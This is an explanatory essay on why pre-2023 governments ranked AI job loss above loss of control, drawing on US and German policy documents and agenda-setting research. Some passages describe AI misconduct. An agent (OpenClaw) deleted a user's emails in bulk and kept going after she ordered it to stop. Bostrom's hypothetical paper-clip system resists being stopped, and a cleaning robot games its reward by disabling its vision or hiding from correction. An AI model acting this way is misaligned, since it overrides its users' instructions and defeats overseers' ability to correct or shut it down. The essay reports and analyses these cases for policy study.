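# Why governments treated job loss as AI's one large risk before 2023, and what followed from it

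## What governments said about AI risk from 2013 to 2022

Between 2013 and 2022, several dozen governments published their first policy documents on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that do tasks that normally require human intelligence, often by learning from data. The documents dealt mostly with growth, research and skills. According to a common account of the period, when officials did write about dangers to society as a whole, they wrote about job loss, saying that machines might displace workers in large numbers and that governments should prepare. In the same account, officials set aside the other large worry about AI, that people might one day build systems they could no longer control.

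Governments now appear to consider other AI risks alongside job loss. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, they commissioned a regular scientific review of AI risks. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), discusses loss of control and labour-market effects in consecutive sections, treating both as worth policymakers' time.

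The change raises two questions. The first is why officials in the earlier period chose job loss as the danger to write about, and the second is how that choice affected later policy on catastrophic risk. Answering one does not settle the other. Officials may have had excellent reasons in 2016 for putting jobs first and still have set their successors back several years. Or they may have chosen badly but left their successors better off by hiring people who understood AI.

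Some official texts mention risks other than job loss, so the common claim that it was the *one* large risk governments acknowledged is open to dispute. China's 2017 plan, which circulates in English as *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2023), lists changes in employment structure first among possible problems, followed by law and social ethics, personal privacy and international relations. Deciding whether problems like these amount to large risks, and how many governments wrote them down, requires reading the texts themselves.

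### Job loss, loss of control and catastrophe

*Technological unemployment* is joblessness that arises when machines take over work faster than displaced people find new work. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, took the idea from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in the 1930s that ways of saving labour would multiply faster than new uses for it. Jobs disappear all the time, and unemployment rises when new ones stop keeping pace. The US Executive Office of the President noted in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 percent of all US jobs every three months, while slightly more jobs are created over the same period.

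A familiar case is the telephone operator, who connected calls by hand. In the early 1900s, this was among the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches across more than half of the national telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024) compared cities that switched at different times and found that most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew. Women who were already operators were more likely a decade later to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work.

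So automation there harmed particular women in a particular trade. Job loss would be a *transformative risk*, one that would change the whole of society, only if displacement struck many occupations at about the same time or went on so long that the usual recovery never came.

*Loss of control* means a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A small example occurred in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), had given an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) called OpenClaw access to her email. It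 began deleting her messages in bulk, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes the screenshots she posted of herself ordering it to stop. It deleted hundreds of emails, and she could not stop it remotely. She had to intervene physically, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

Yue lost some emails before regaining control. In the scenarios that worry researchers, regaining control is either impossible or requires enormous sacrifices. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such an outcome. The system must be able to undermine human control, for instance by evading monitoring or copying itself to other machines. It must tend to use that ability. And people must have deployed it somewhere it can do damage, with access to money, computers or infrastructure. They distinguish this from a slower process in which people rely on AI for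 so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them. Experts disagree sharply. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

Much of the disagreement concerns machines that did not exist in the 2010s. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which official texts of the period often call "General AI", is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The National Science and Technology Council, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), contrasted it with "Narrow AI", which handles one kind of task, such as translating text or recognising images. A narrow system might translate a menu well but be unable to plan a trip, while AGI could do both and office work too.

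The fear of job loss and the fear of losing control of AI therefore overlap more than they seem to. Narrow AI is enough to displace a cashier. But according to Bengio and colleagues, the economists who expect a deep and lasting fall in employment assume AI that outperforms people at nearly every task. People who worry about losing control of AI have a similar system in mind.

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the broadest of these terms. It covers very large and possibly irreversible harm from AI, whether through loss of control or through people who use AI to kill on a mass scale. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses similar wording, referring to consequences that are widespread, severe and difficult to reverse. The Covid-19 pandemic, though not caused by AI, was roughly this kind of harm. It reached nearly every country, killed millions of people, and had effects that nobody could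 fully reverse. AI could contribute fairly directly to such a harm by helping people make biological weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making these weapons.

Job loss and catastrophe differ most clearly in how reversible they are. A government that underestimates job losses can still pay benefits and fund retraining once the losses show up in the statistics, although this help will be late and imperfect. It would have no comparable chance to correct its mistake after human extinction.

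### From the Oxford estimate to ChatGPT

In September 2013, Frey and Osborne of the University of Oxford published their finding that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. This became known as the 47 percent estimate. They thanked several people for suggestions, including Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who was then working on a very different danger from the same technology.

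Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. In its best-known illustration, someone gives such a system the single goal of making paper clips. As Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) retells the story, the system diverts resources from everything else people need, and people try to stop it. Nobody has programmed the system to be hostile, but it protects itself because being stopped would mean fewer paper clips, and it probably wins because it is much cleverer than its opponents.

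The worry was decades old by 2014. The computer scientist I. J. Good had written in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had also raised the question of control. But the people raising it were now more prominent. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, warned that AI's "long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI systems robust and beneficial. Many specialists were unmoved. The AI researcher Andrew Ng is supposed to have said in 2015 that worrying about such things was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

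The White House published two reports on AI in late 2016. The October report was a general survey, in which officials judged that fears of superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy. The December report was entirely about automation and the economy, and it drew on the Oxford estimate, as the Oxford Martin School (2016), Frey and Osborne's institution, announced. In its online introduction to the December report, the White House (2016) named drivers and cashiers as workers who could expect to lose their jobs or see them reorganised.

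Governments then began publishing national AI strategies, which set out their aims, spending and rules for AI. Canada released the first in March 2017, and China's State Council issued its plan that July. According to Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), the council aimed for an industry with annual revenue above one trillion yuan by 2030, and pledged to study AI's effect on employment and prepare economic policies in response. By December 2020, more than 30 other countries and regions had followed Canada, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021). *G20.AI* (2022), from the Indian think tank ORF, puts the number at more than 60 countries in five years.

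Those numbers can mislead anyone looking for opinions about risk, because the strategies were mainly plans for getting more AI. CIFAR's *Building an AI World* (2018) compared the 18 strategies that were funded by late 2018. Industrial development was the top priority in 8 of them, and scientific research was a top priority in 7. Even if job loss was the danger governments took most seriously, it was a secondary subject in these documents.

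The UK's *National AI Strategy* (September 2021) said the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AGI whose aims diverge from human ones. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write fluently about almost anything. Americans adopted this kind of AI faster than they had adopted the personal computer or the internet. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, hundreds of prominent people had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and governments could hardly treat the subject as a curiosity any longer.

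### Acknowledging a risk and acting on it

Most of the events in this chronology are publications, which are weak evidence of what governments did. Officials can acknowledge a risk in a document without acting on it, which would mean spending money, creating an office, hiring staff or passing a law. The explanation of why officials chose job loss rests mainly on documents because the choice was about what to write. Showing that this choice delayed or helped later policy also requires evidence from budgets, statutes and the founding dates of institutions.

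In the December 2016 report, Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, and his fellow signatories wrote that "aggressive policy action" would be needed to help Americans whom automation left worse off. They recommended more education and training, stronger unemployment insurance and a new programme of wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. But the Obama administration had a month left in office, and the report left the response to "the next Administration and its successors". GeekWire quoted Furman urging the country at least not to roll back the support it already had.

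On 24 March 2017 the new US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the loss of human jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen". He put it 50 to 100 years away, according to Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017), and added that he was "not worried at all" about robots displacing people in the near future. Three months earlier, under the previous administration, the US government had published a report on the disruption of millions of livelihoods. That report reflects the US position only in the last weeks of 2016, so a count of government documents alone would overstate how seriously the United States took AI job loss.

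It can be just as hard to tell whether a government acted because of AI. The Executive Office of the President conceded that most of its proposals would be worth adopting whether or not AI disrupted the labour market. A later increase in spending on retraining might therefore have nothing to do with AI, even if a minister mentioned robots when announcing it. Governments also fund such programmes in response to trade, recessions and ordinary party politics.

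The gap was at first even wider for loss of control. When the British government acknowledged the risk in 2021, it promised to assess it and coordinate work on it across departments, but placed no obligations on companies. Obligations came in 2025, when California passed Senate Bill 53. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) explains that the law counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice, from the same year, classes loss of control as a systemic risk that companies have to assess and reduce.

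## The officials' case: job loss was near, loss of control was remote

In a general survey of AI published on 12 October 2016, the Obama administration explained in some detail why it was leaving loss of control for later. The survey came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US government agencies. The council's AI subcommittee had members from agencies as different as the Department of Labor and the National Security Agency, and officials had held five public workshops that year, including one on safety and control.

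The officials had evidently listened to people who were worried. The council acknowledged that an intelligence explosion could put machines beyond human control and, at worst, lead to human extinction, but it judged that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

### A forecast of decades

Officials focused on job loss mainly because they expected it much sooner than loss of control. In a covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. The council wrote that General AI was at least decades away, and described this as the consensus of private-sector experts.

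Officials who knew the record of past AI predictions had good grounds for discounting the latest one, even from eminent people. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay humans at chess within ten years, and it took forty. The council also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, in which most forecasters expected General AI within the next 20 years.

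Officials also doubted that existing systems were leading towards General AI. Engineers seemed to need separate methods for each task, so a program that improved at chess was no closer to translating Spanish.

Officials could predict job loss from technology that already existed. Some of the evidence came from public comments collected in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). X, a research company owned by Google's parent, reported that its self-driving cars had already covered more than 1.7 million miles on public roads. Chris Nicholson of the AI company Skymind said driverless vehicles would affect 3.5 million American truckers and more than 5 million related jobs. The council itself expected AI's main short-term economic effect to be the automation of new tasks, and thought lower-wage jobs would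 suffer most.

Officials were in effect ranking the two dangers by how near they were rather than by how bad they could get. They feared that automation would cost jobs, lower wages and widen inequality, while the worst outcome they described from General AI was extinction. Even the nearer danger did not alarm everyone. Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, had said in July that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Dealing with the nearer danger first makes sense if the distant one can wait, but less sense if preparing for it takes decades.

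### The sceptics who wrote in

Officials could draw on outside views about General AI as well as their own judgement. The White House invited comments from the public and received 161 responses (White House, 2016). One citizen asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*, and someone who signed as "Concerned Truck Driver" warned that AI research would automate one of the country's most common jobs. Safety researchers also sent comments, but two large professional societies were among those sceptical about General AI.

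The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which described itself as the world's largest AI society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of Nick Bostrom's account of superintelligence. It thought successes such as DeepMind's Go-playing program had misled people into thinking that machines had general intelligence. This strongly supported the officials' forecast, though it is in tension with a survey the council cited, in which half the researchers gave human-level AI at least even odds of arriving by 2040.

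The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, took a similar view. Its officers wrote in a submission that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. They feared that exaggerated hopes would lead to disappointment and then to a backlash against research. They also listed "technological unemployment" among AI's possible effects, so officials could find support in one expert document for both their concern about job loss and their view that loss of control was remote.

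The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argued that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient and acquire a will of their own. This is a poor objection, because the machine in Bostrom's paper-clip story would be dangerous without consciousness, as long as it had a goal and enough ability to pursue it.

Writing for the Niskanen Center, a libertarian advocacy group, Hagemann (2016) called both runaway AI and the loss of up to half of all jobs "extremely speculative" in *Public Interest Comment*. He therefore agreed with officials that loss of control was remote, but not that job loss was near. He wanted regulators to hold back until harm became a realistic prospect. He argued partly that nobody could quantify the danger from runaway AI, citing the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks that people can put odds on and uncertainties that they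 cannot. But a danger that nobody can quantify may still be large.

All four organisations stood to gain if AI caused little alarm. The professional societies wanted more money for research, and the Chamber and the Niskanen Center wanted to avoid new regulation. Those interests do not make their forecasts wrong, and the AAAI at least took safety seriously. It called safety research urgent and proposed a new discipline of AI safety engineering, which the council also recommended. The AAAI went further than the council by suggesting that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them.

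### Obama's interview with *Wired*

On the day the council published its report, *Wired* put online a conversation between Barack Obama, who was guest-editing its November issue, and Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. Obama said that, from talking to his top science advisers, he thought General AI was "still a reasonably long way away". Jezebel's headline, *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life*, is a fair summary of how people read the interview.

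Obama said he raised the economy because most people "aren't spending a lot of time right now worrying about singularity", the point at which machines race far ahead of human intelligence. They were wondering, he said, whether a machine would replace them at work (Boing Boing, 2016). He was describing the public's worries, so someone could agree with him and still think the singularity was the greater danger. But an elected politician has reason to address what the public is worried about.

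His own view of jobs was fairly hopeful. In the extracts published in ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, he said that people had generally found new work after earlier technologies arrived, and that living standards had risen. But he thought this period might be slightly different because AI applied to so many kinds of work. He expected highly skilled people to do very well, while those with few skills might become redundant or have their wages held down.

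He also said he had told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". In the passage quoted in Futurism's *Obama*, he said they should worry instead about hostile states and other groups using AI to break into computer systems. He regarded this as much the same kind of problem as existing cybersecurity work.

In 2016 Obama had a catastrophic AI risk in mind. Uproxx quotes him imagining an algorithm whose only job was to "penetrate the nuclear codes" and work out how to launch missiles. Such a program would be narrow AI, and it could kill millions of people. He thought the danger would come from people misusing a specialised system, and he assigned it to officials who already dealt with hackers.

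### The same policies either way

The council's case did not rest on its forecast alone. Officials also argued that, for the time being, it hardly mattered who was right about superintelligence, because the government should do almost the same things in either case. The argument can be set out like this:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. Until it is closer, the best way to prepare is to work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
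3. The government has good reason to do all this even if General AI never becomes dangerous.
4. Near-term policy should therefore be almost the same whether or not the fears are justified, and the fears should have little influence on it.

The reasoning is sound up to a point, since people who would make the same preparations under any forecast do not need to know which forecast is right. It was also useful to officials, because the experts they consulted put the arrival of General AI anywhere from 2030 to centuries away, and officials could act without settling that dispute. Even someone who thought superintelligence might well kill everyone could accept the argument, provided that the preparations were the right ones.

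Policies that are "almost" the same can still differ greatly in funding. A government that thinks extinction is a serious possibility should presumably pay for much more research on controlling AI than one that thinks it is a fantasy. Obama told *Wired* that matching the space programme's former share of the economy would mean spending $80 billion a year on AI, and that the actual figure was probably less than a billion. The council put unclassified federal research at about $1.1 billion in 2015. Officials hoped to avoid the question of how justified the fears were, but the share of any such budget that should go to research on control depends on the answer.

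The argument also doesn't justify putting jobs first. Officials named security, privacy and safety as the present problems to work on as preparation, and left the economic questions to a separate White House working group. Retraining truck drivers may be an excellent policy, but it doesn't teach anyone how to stop a machine that resists being switched off. The case for attention to jobs had to rest on how near job loss was and how many people it could hurt.

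Putting off a danger like this is safe only if two further assumptions hold. Work on present problems has to produce skills and methods that still help when the systems are far more capable, and warning has to come early enough for people to use them.

### Whether the work would carry over

Good evidence supported the first assumption, at least for some kinds of safety work. The council quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others about an imaginary cleaning robot. If its designers reward the robot for finding no mess, it might disable its own vision, or hide from people so that they cannot tell it about new messes. These failures are comic, but they involve a machine that pursues its goal by avoiding correction, which people also fear from a much more powerful system. A method that reliably prevented such failures would be useful for both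 the robot and the more powerful system.

The AAAI took the strongest version of this view, writing that loss of control of AI systems was "no different" from loss of control of other autonomous systems. If so, AI developers could learn a good deal from engineers who worked on aircraft and power plants. The council agreed that they could, and wanted AI to become a mature engineering field that relied on established theory and rigorous methods instead of intuition.

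Other present-day work would carry over less well. Privacy rules may protect medical records without making a dangerous machine any easier to shut down. Some of the best methods for handling existing systems also rely on people surviving their mistakes. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said at one of the workshops that the most effective way to avoid unintended outcomes was extensive testing, and that developers should make a long list of bad outcomes and create tests to rule each one out.

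This can fail, as the council's own example shows. A photo-captioning program labelled some pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla", although it had performed well on a high percentage of test photos. Its developers had not thought to look for that error. Once they knew about it, they could add a test, and the harm, though real, was limited. If a system escaped human control, people might not be able to add the missing test. Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in his own submission that a powerful system might find clever ways around the constraints people had put on it.

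### Whether the warning would come in time

In a passage quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, Obama saw some prudence in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. He was not certain that it would ever come, but if it came over three decades, or five, he was confident that later generations "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out".

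Obama thought the public health approach to pandemics might also help with threats from AI. In remarks reproduced by Schneier (2016) in *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More*, he said that no wall can keep out an airborne flu, so countries need public health systems that notice an outbreak early and have protocols ready for making vaccines. This approach needs both early warning and a prepared response. But in the same interview Obama said that international norms, protocols and ways of verifying compliance were still in their infancy for AI, and he suggested keeping somebody close to the power cord in case of an emergency.

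The council asked researchers how the government could tell that General AI was approaching, and they gave three kinds of answer. Some would look for a single system that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others would look for one method that replaced several separate ones. The rest would watch for progress on particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which what a system learns from one task helps it with another. For instance, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian.

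These signs could appear at different times. By the early 2020s, language models could translate between many languages and write poetry in Russian, while no robot could clean a house as well as a person. Someone using the council's list would have found one milestone reached and another apparently far off, with no obvious way to tell how close General AI was.

Waiting for a clear sign of danger is safe only if the sign comes early enough for people to prepare. The council's policies might have helped, since research done in advance shortens the preparation and careful monitoring gives earlier warning. But some of the evidence in its own report suggests that there could still be too little time.

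Researchers had told the council that major advances in computer science take 15 years or more to go from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If a reliable way of controlling General AI took that long, work on it would have to start at least 15 years before General AI arrived. But the council also cited a large review of technology forecasts, which found that predictions more than 10 years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. So when the work had to start, forecasters could do little better than guess General AI's arrival date.

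Officials had a reasonable reply, which was to start some of the research without waiting for a forecast. They could also have pointed out that an advance towards General AI would need years to mature, and that people would notice. Recent experience was less reassuring, because the best system's error rate on a well-known test of image recognition fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent. The council noted that the pace of improvement in this period had surprised AI experts, who were supposed to give the warning.

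Monitoring also depended on access to research. In 2016 most basic AI research came from academics and from companies that regularly published their findings. The council recognised that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make progress harder to follow. It recommended, but did not propose to require, that industry keep the government informed, including about milestones that companies expected to reach soon.

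### A risk put off

The council still wrote that prudence called for some attention to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, and it recommended that the government give priority to basic and long-term AI research. MIRI, which had been warning about advanced AI for years, called the report "very promising". Some of the research policy also outlasted the administration. The government's June 2019 update largely kept the federal research plan that accompanied the council's report, according to *Trends in Responses to the RFI on the Update to the 2016* (2020), a paper from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

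But officials were much more definite about jobs. They asked for the follow-up report on automation by the end of 2016 and wanted it to outline policy responses. For General AI, they asked the AI subcommittee to watch for milestones and report regularly to senior officials, and recommended that the government monitor other countries in the same way. They set no date for the first of these regular reports and did not say what the government should do if researchers reached a milestone.

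## The institutional explanation: job loss already had ministries, experts and voters

According to the institutional explanation, officials wrote about jobs mainly because job loss was a danger that existing institutions could handle. When the White House's science council asked for a follow-up report on automation in October 2016, the US government already employed many people who could use one. It had a Department of Labor, monthly unemployment figures and decades of experience with retraining, and it had appointed a national commission on automation in 1964. Nobody in the government had a similar responsibility for machines that might escape human control.

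The institutional explanation is compatible with the officials' own account. They may have sincerely believed that General AI was decades away and also have had nobody to hand the problem to. But if the forecast was what held officials back, a nearer one should have been enough to change policy, whereas if the obstacle was the lack of a responsible body, they might have accepted the nearer forecast and still done little.

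### How a problem gets onto the agenda

*Agenda-setting* is the contest over which problems a government takes up, since it can never work on all of them. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applied an influential account of agenda-setting, proposed by the political scientist John Kingdon in 1984, to US AI policy. Kingdon described three partly independent streams. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a statistic or a dramatic event. In the second, specialists work on remedies and drop those that seem unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable. In the third, politics, the public mood, interest groups and the party in power affect how willing a government is to listen. A problem reaches the agenda when somebody manages to connect the three.

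The sociologist Joseph Gusfield had argued a few years earlier that public problems have owners, meaning groups that everyone else expects to define the problem and say what to do about it. His example was drink-driving in the United States. Americans mostly blamed the deaths on drunk drivers, though they could have partly blamed unsafe cars or bars that customers could reach only by driving, so the problem became the responsibility of police, courts and alcohol specialists.

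Together, these theories suggest that governments take up a danger when an existing body is responsible for it, experts can measure it, a remedy is ready and politicians expect a reward for acting. Drink-driving met all four conditions. Police and courts were responsible for it, a breath test measured it, judges could take away licences, and few politicians lose votes by being tough on drunk drivers. The first three conditions make up a problem's *institutional fit*, which is how well it matches the remit, expertise and tools of existing bodies. The fourth depends on *electoral salience*, which is how much an issue affects votes, or how much politicians believe it does.

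### Germany's "Work 4.0"

The same conditions held in Germany, where the labour minister, Andrea Nahles, opened a national consultation on digital work in April 2015. She called it Work 4.0, after "Industry 4.0", a German name for highly automated and networked manufacturing. The consultation began with a green paper, the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs' *Re-Imagining Work* (2015). In her foreword, Nahles wondered what would become of a lorry driver. He might control several driverless lorries at once from a logistics centre, or he might be unable to find work. If he moved on to something else, she asked, "Will our institutions have supported him in doing so?"

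Her ministry was already responsible for many of those institutions, and it devoted a chapter to them. The chapter covers labour law, unemployment insurance, job centres, pensions, workplace safety and the works councils that staff can set up in any establishment with at least five employees. Officials described how digital work might strain each of them. The state pension, for instance, mainly covered employees, so people who became self-employed through online platforms might lose its protection.

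The ministry could also have the danger measured, and it commissioned a study from a research institute in Mannheim. *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland* (Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn, 2015) applied the Oxford estimate to German workers and found that 42 percent worked in occupations at high risk of automation. When the researchers instead assessed the tasks people did in their particular jobs, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 12 percent. They could calculate both figures from existing statistics because the US Labor Department had detailed descriptions of 903 occupations and Germany counted workers by occupation.

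The ministry had a remedy that made sense whether the figure was 42 or 12 percent, though the drop might have made the project less urgent. Bonin and colleagues thought large effects on total employment unlikely. They still recommended more training, because workers would have to take on harder tasks even if they kept their jobs, and low-paid workers would find this most difficult.

American officials used the numbers in much the same way. President Obama's economic advisers matched the Oxford risk scores to hourly wages and concluded that the country needed a strong training programme. The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects* attributes the estimate's success to its giving policymakers "quantitative, actionable information". The university wrote this for a national assessment that affects its research funding, so it had good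 reason to exaggerate the influence. Still, the public was clearly interested, as an online BBC tool that let people look up their own occupation's risk received 1.3 million views on its first day.

Organised groups in Germany were also ready to take part. Eurofound's *Germany* reports that the trade union confederation held a congress on digitalisation in November 2015, and that its president said the change could bring growth and better work. The government took contributions from businesses, unions and charities, and MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Future of Work in the Digital Age* mentions a representative survey of 1,200 citizens.

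The result, in November 2016, was a white paper of nearly 300 pages. Its main proposal was to gradually turn unemployment insurance into "employment insurance", which would give people a right to career advice and training before they lost a job. Other ideas included more choice over working hours and a personal account, given to each worker at the start of working life, to spend on education or a career break. In LSE's *How to shape the future of work*, Silke Breimaier, who worked for a foundation close to Nahles's party, the Social Democrats, found a "distinct social democratic thumbprint" on the white paper. She thought the future of work gave left-wing parties a chance to offer voters a new story.

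By then the process had moved some way from mass unemployment. The white paper mostly assumed that occupations would change a great deal without mass job losses, and many of its proposals covered matters such as working time, which the ministry would have had to deal with anyway. Officials concentrated on the parts of the problem they had tools for. They did so much work on a danger their own study had found to be modest that the institutional explanation fits better than the idea that officials simply respond to the size of a danger.

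But Work 4.0 came from a labour ministry, which would be expected to write about labour. It is good evidence that a danger gets thorough treatment when an institution is already responsible for it. It doesn't show that the German government compared job loss with loss of control and preferred to work on job loss.

### Who would have dealt with loss of control?

In Washington, the science council came closest to being responsible for the risk of losing control of AI. The road safety agency dealt with self-driving cars and the armed forces with their own weapons, but neither was responsible for a general-purpose system that might pursue the wrong goal in any setting. The council treated loss of control as a subject for research and monitoring, roughly as one would expect from a body whose job was to coordinate research.

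The risk of losing control of General AI offered little to measure. Surveys had asked AI researchers when they expected General AI, and the council suggested repeating them to see how opinion changed. It also suggested forecasting tournaments, in which people stake money on their predictions, and studying trends in publications and patents. These methods would help to estimate how soon General AI might arrive, but not how likely people were to lose control of it afterwards. The 47 percent estimate was also a forecast, and a disputed one, but it concerned workers the government already counted, such as cashiers and drivers.

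The available remedies for loss of control were research projects. In a submission to the White House, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford listed four that it called "shovel ready". One was interruptibility, which means keeping a machine from resisting when people try to stop it. A warehouse robot that earns points for every box it moves might learn that it earns fewer when it is switched off, and start avoiding the person with the switch. The other three were supervising a system when feedback is scarce, preventing it from getting its reward by a destructive shortcut, and working out what users want from how they behave. A labour minister worried about truck drivers could pay for a training course the next year, but a minister worried about loss of control could pay researchers to look for a method without knowing whether they would find one.

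It is also hard to see which voters would have rewarded that minister. *Is technology governance changing* examines whether public discussion of AI and messages from members of the US Congresses that sat from 2017 to the start of 2021 tended to follow one another. Policymakers followed the public's attention to AI only when the public was discussing its economic side. Whether or not automation changed how people voted, politicians' belief that it could may have been enough to put job loss on the agenda.

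### What reached the US agenda

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, examined 63 AI documents, about 2,300 pages in all, that the US government published between 2016 and 2020 and later listed on its AI website as key strategic documents. He recorded which problems, remedies and events officials mentioned in each paragraph. AGI came up less than once per document on average, so he left it out of his main analysis. The 16 problems he kept came up 4,689 times in total. He also found that the warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which had been widely covered in the press, were "hardly present".

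Problems with the workforce and education appear in 49 of the 63 documents, but much of this material is about a shortage of people with technical skills, which is nearly the opposite of job loss. The documents often call for training, but they so rarely call for reforming the safety net or redistributing income through taxes that Schiff dropped those proposals from his analysis of remedies. The problem officials raised most often was that the country might miss out on AI's benefits. American officials seem to have discussed displaced workers mainly where the answer was training, which they also wanted for economic growth.

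Schiff suggests that agencies interpret broad concerns through their usual tools. The road safety agency was comfortable dealing with the safety of self-driving cars, but it had no way to address inequality across society. He also suggests that some remedies went further than American policymakers would accept, and that officials preferred problems that seemed fixable by engineers. He offers these as possible explanations that need further work.

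His counts also have limits. He did all the coding himself, and nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, so lobbying and debates in Congress are mostly missing. His 16 problems included safety and "value alignment", so officials did write about some matters relevant to control, though they rarely mentioned AGI.

### An experiment on state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment that bears on whether politicians pay attention only to dangers with an established place in government. In late 2021 they worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, and an invitation to an online seminar about AI. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams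 after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A comparison group received only basic information about the think tank.

The researchers counted how many legislators clicked on the material, registered for the seminar or attended it. Stories raised engagement by about 30 percent over the basic message, and expert information raised it by about as much. Regardless of party, legislators were as interested in AI's social and ethical effects as in its economic and geopolitical ones.

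This counts against a strong version of the institutional explanation. A state legislature in 2021 was unlikely to have a committee on facial recognition, yet its members still clicked when somebody sent them a story about it. But legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more overall, so capacity mattered. A click is also a very small commitment, and the messages that Schiff and Schiff describe were about existing harms and rivalries. Police had arrested Robert Williams, for example, while nobody could have told a comparable true story about losing control of General AI.

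### Few people asked

Perhaps politicians would have listened, but hardly anyone asked them to do much about loss of control. The experiment makes this simpler explanation more plausible. The 2016 submissions to the White House also support it surprisingly well, because the people most worried about the danger made very modest requests.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote that researchers might be able to get strong guarantees about how advanced systems would behave, and he wanted the government to encourage that work. He hoped policymakers would eventually give developers incentives to cooperate rather than race. But he recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", because experts were so uncertain about AI's future and because the research could save lives. The Future of Life Institute asked for more funding for safety research. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a young research laboratory,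 said public money could help researchers start work early on systems that share their users' values. The passage from the Future of Humanity Institute that MIRI published lists topics without asking for money or rules. Even the sceptical AAAI came closer to proposing regulation than any of them, since it suggested limits on automated decisions.

The council then recommended investment in long-term research. MIRI found the report promising and said that its policy recommendations on AGI "strike us as reasonable". The White House had largely agreed with these groups, and an official who read their submissions would have had little reason to think that a new agency or law was needed.

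Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, was the main exception. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. He wanted governments to regulate it before a disaster, because he thought acting afterwards would be too late. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, said he was surprised by a call for regulation before anybody knew what they were dealing with. Musk answered that government should first learn as much as possible about the state of AI and then write rules.

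The exchange between Musk and Ducey fits both explanations. Musk asked for action that safety researchers had declined to request, which suggests that demand for it had been weak until then. Ducey objected, in effect, that nobody could yet measure the problem, and Musk proposed creating a body that could. Governors were also an odd audience, because US states run unemployment offices but had little to do with advanced AI research.

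### Telling the two explanations apart

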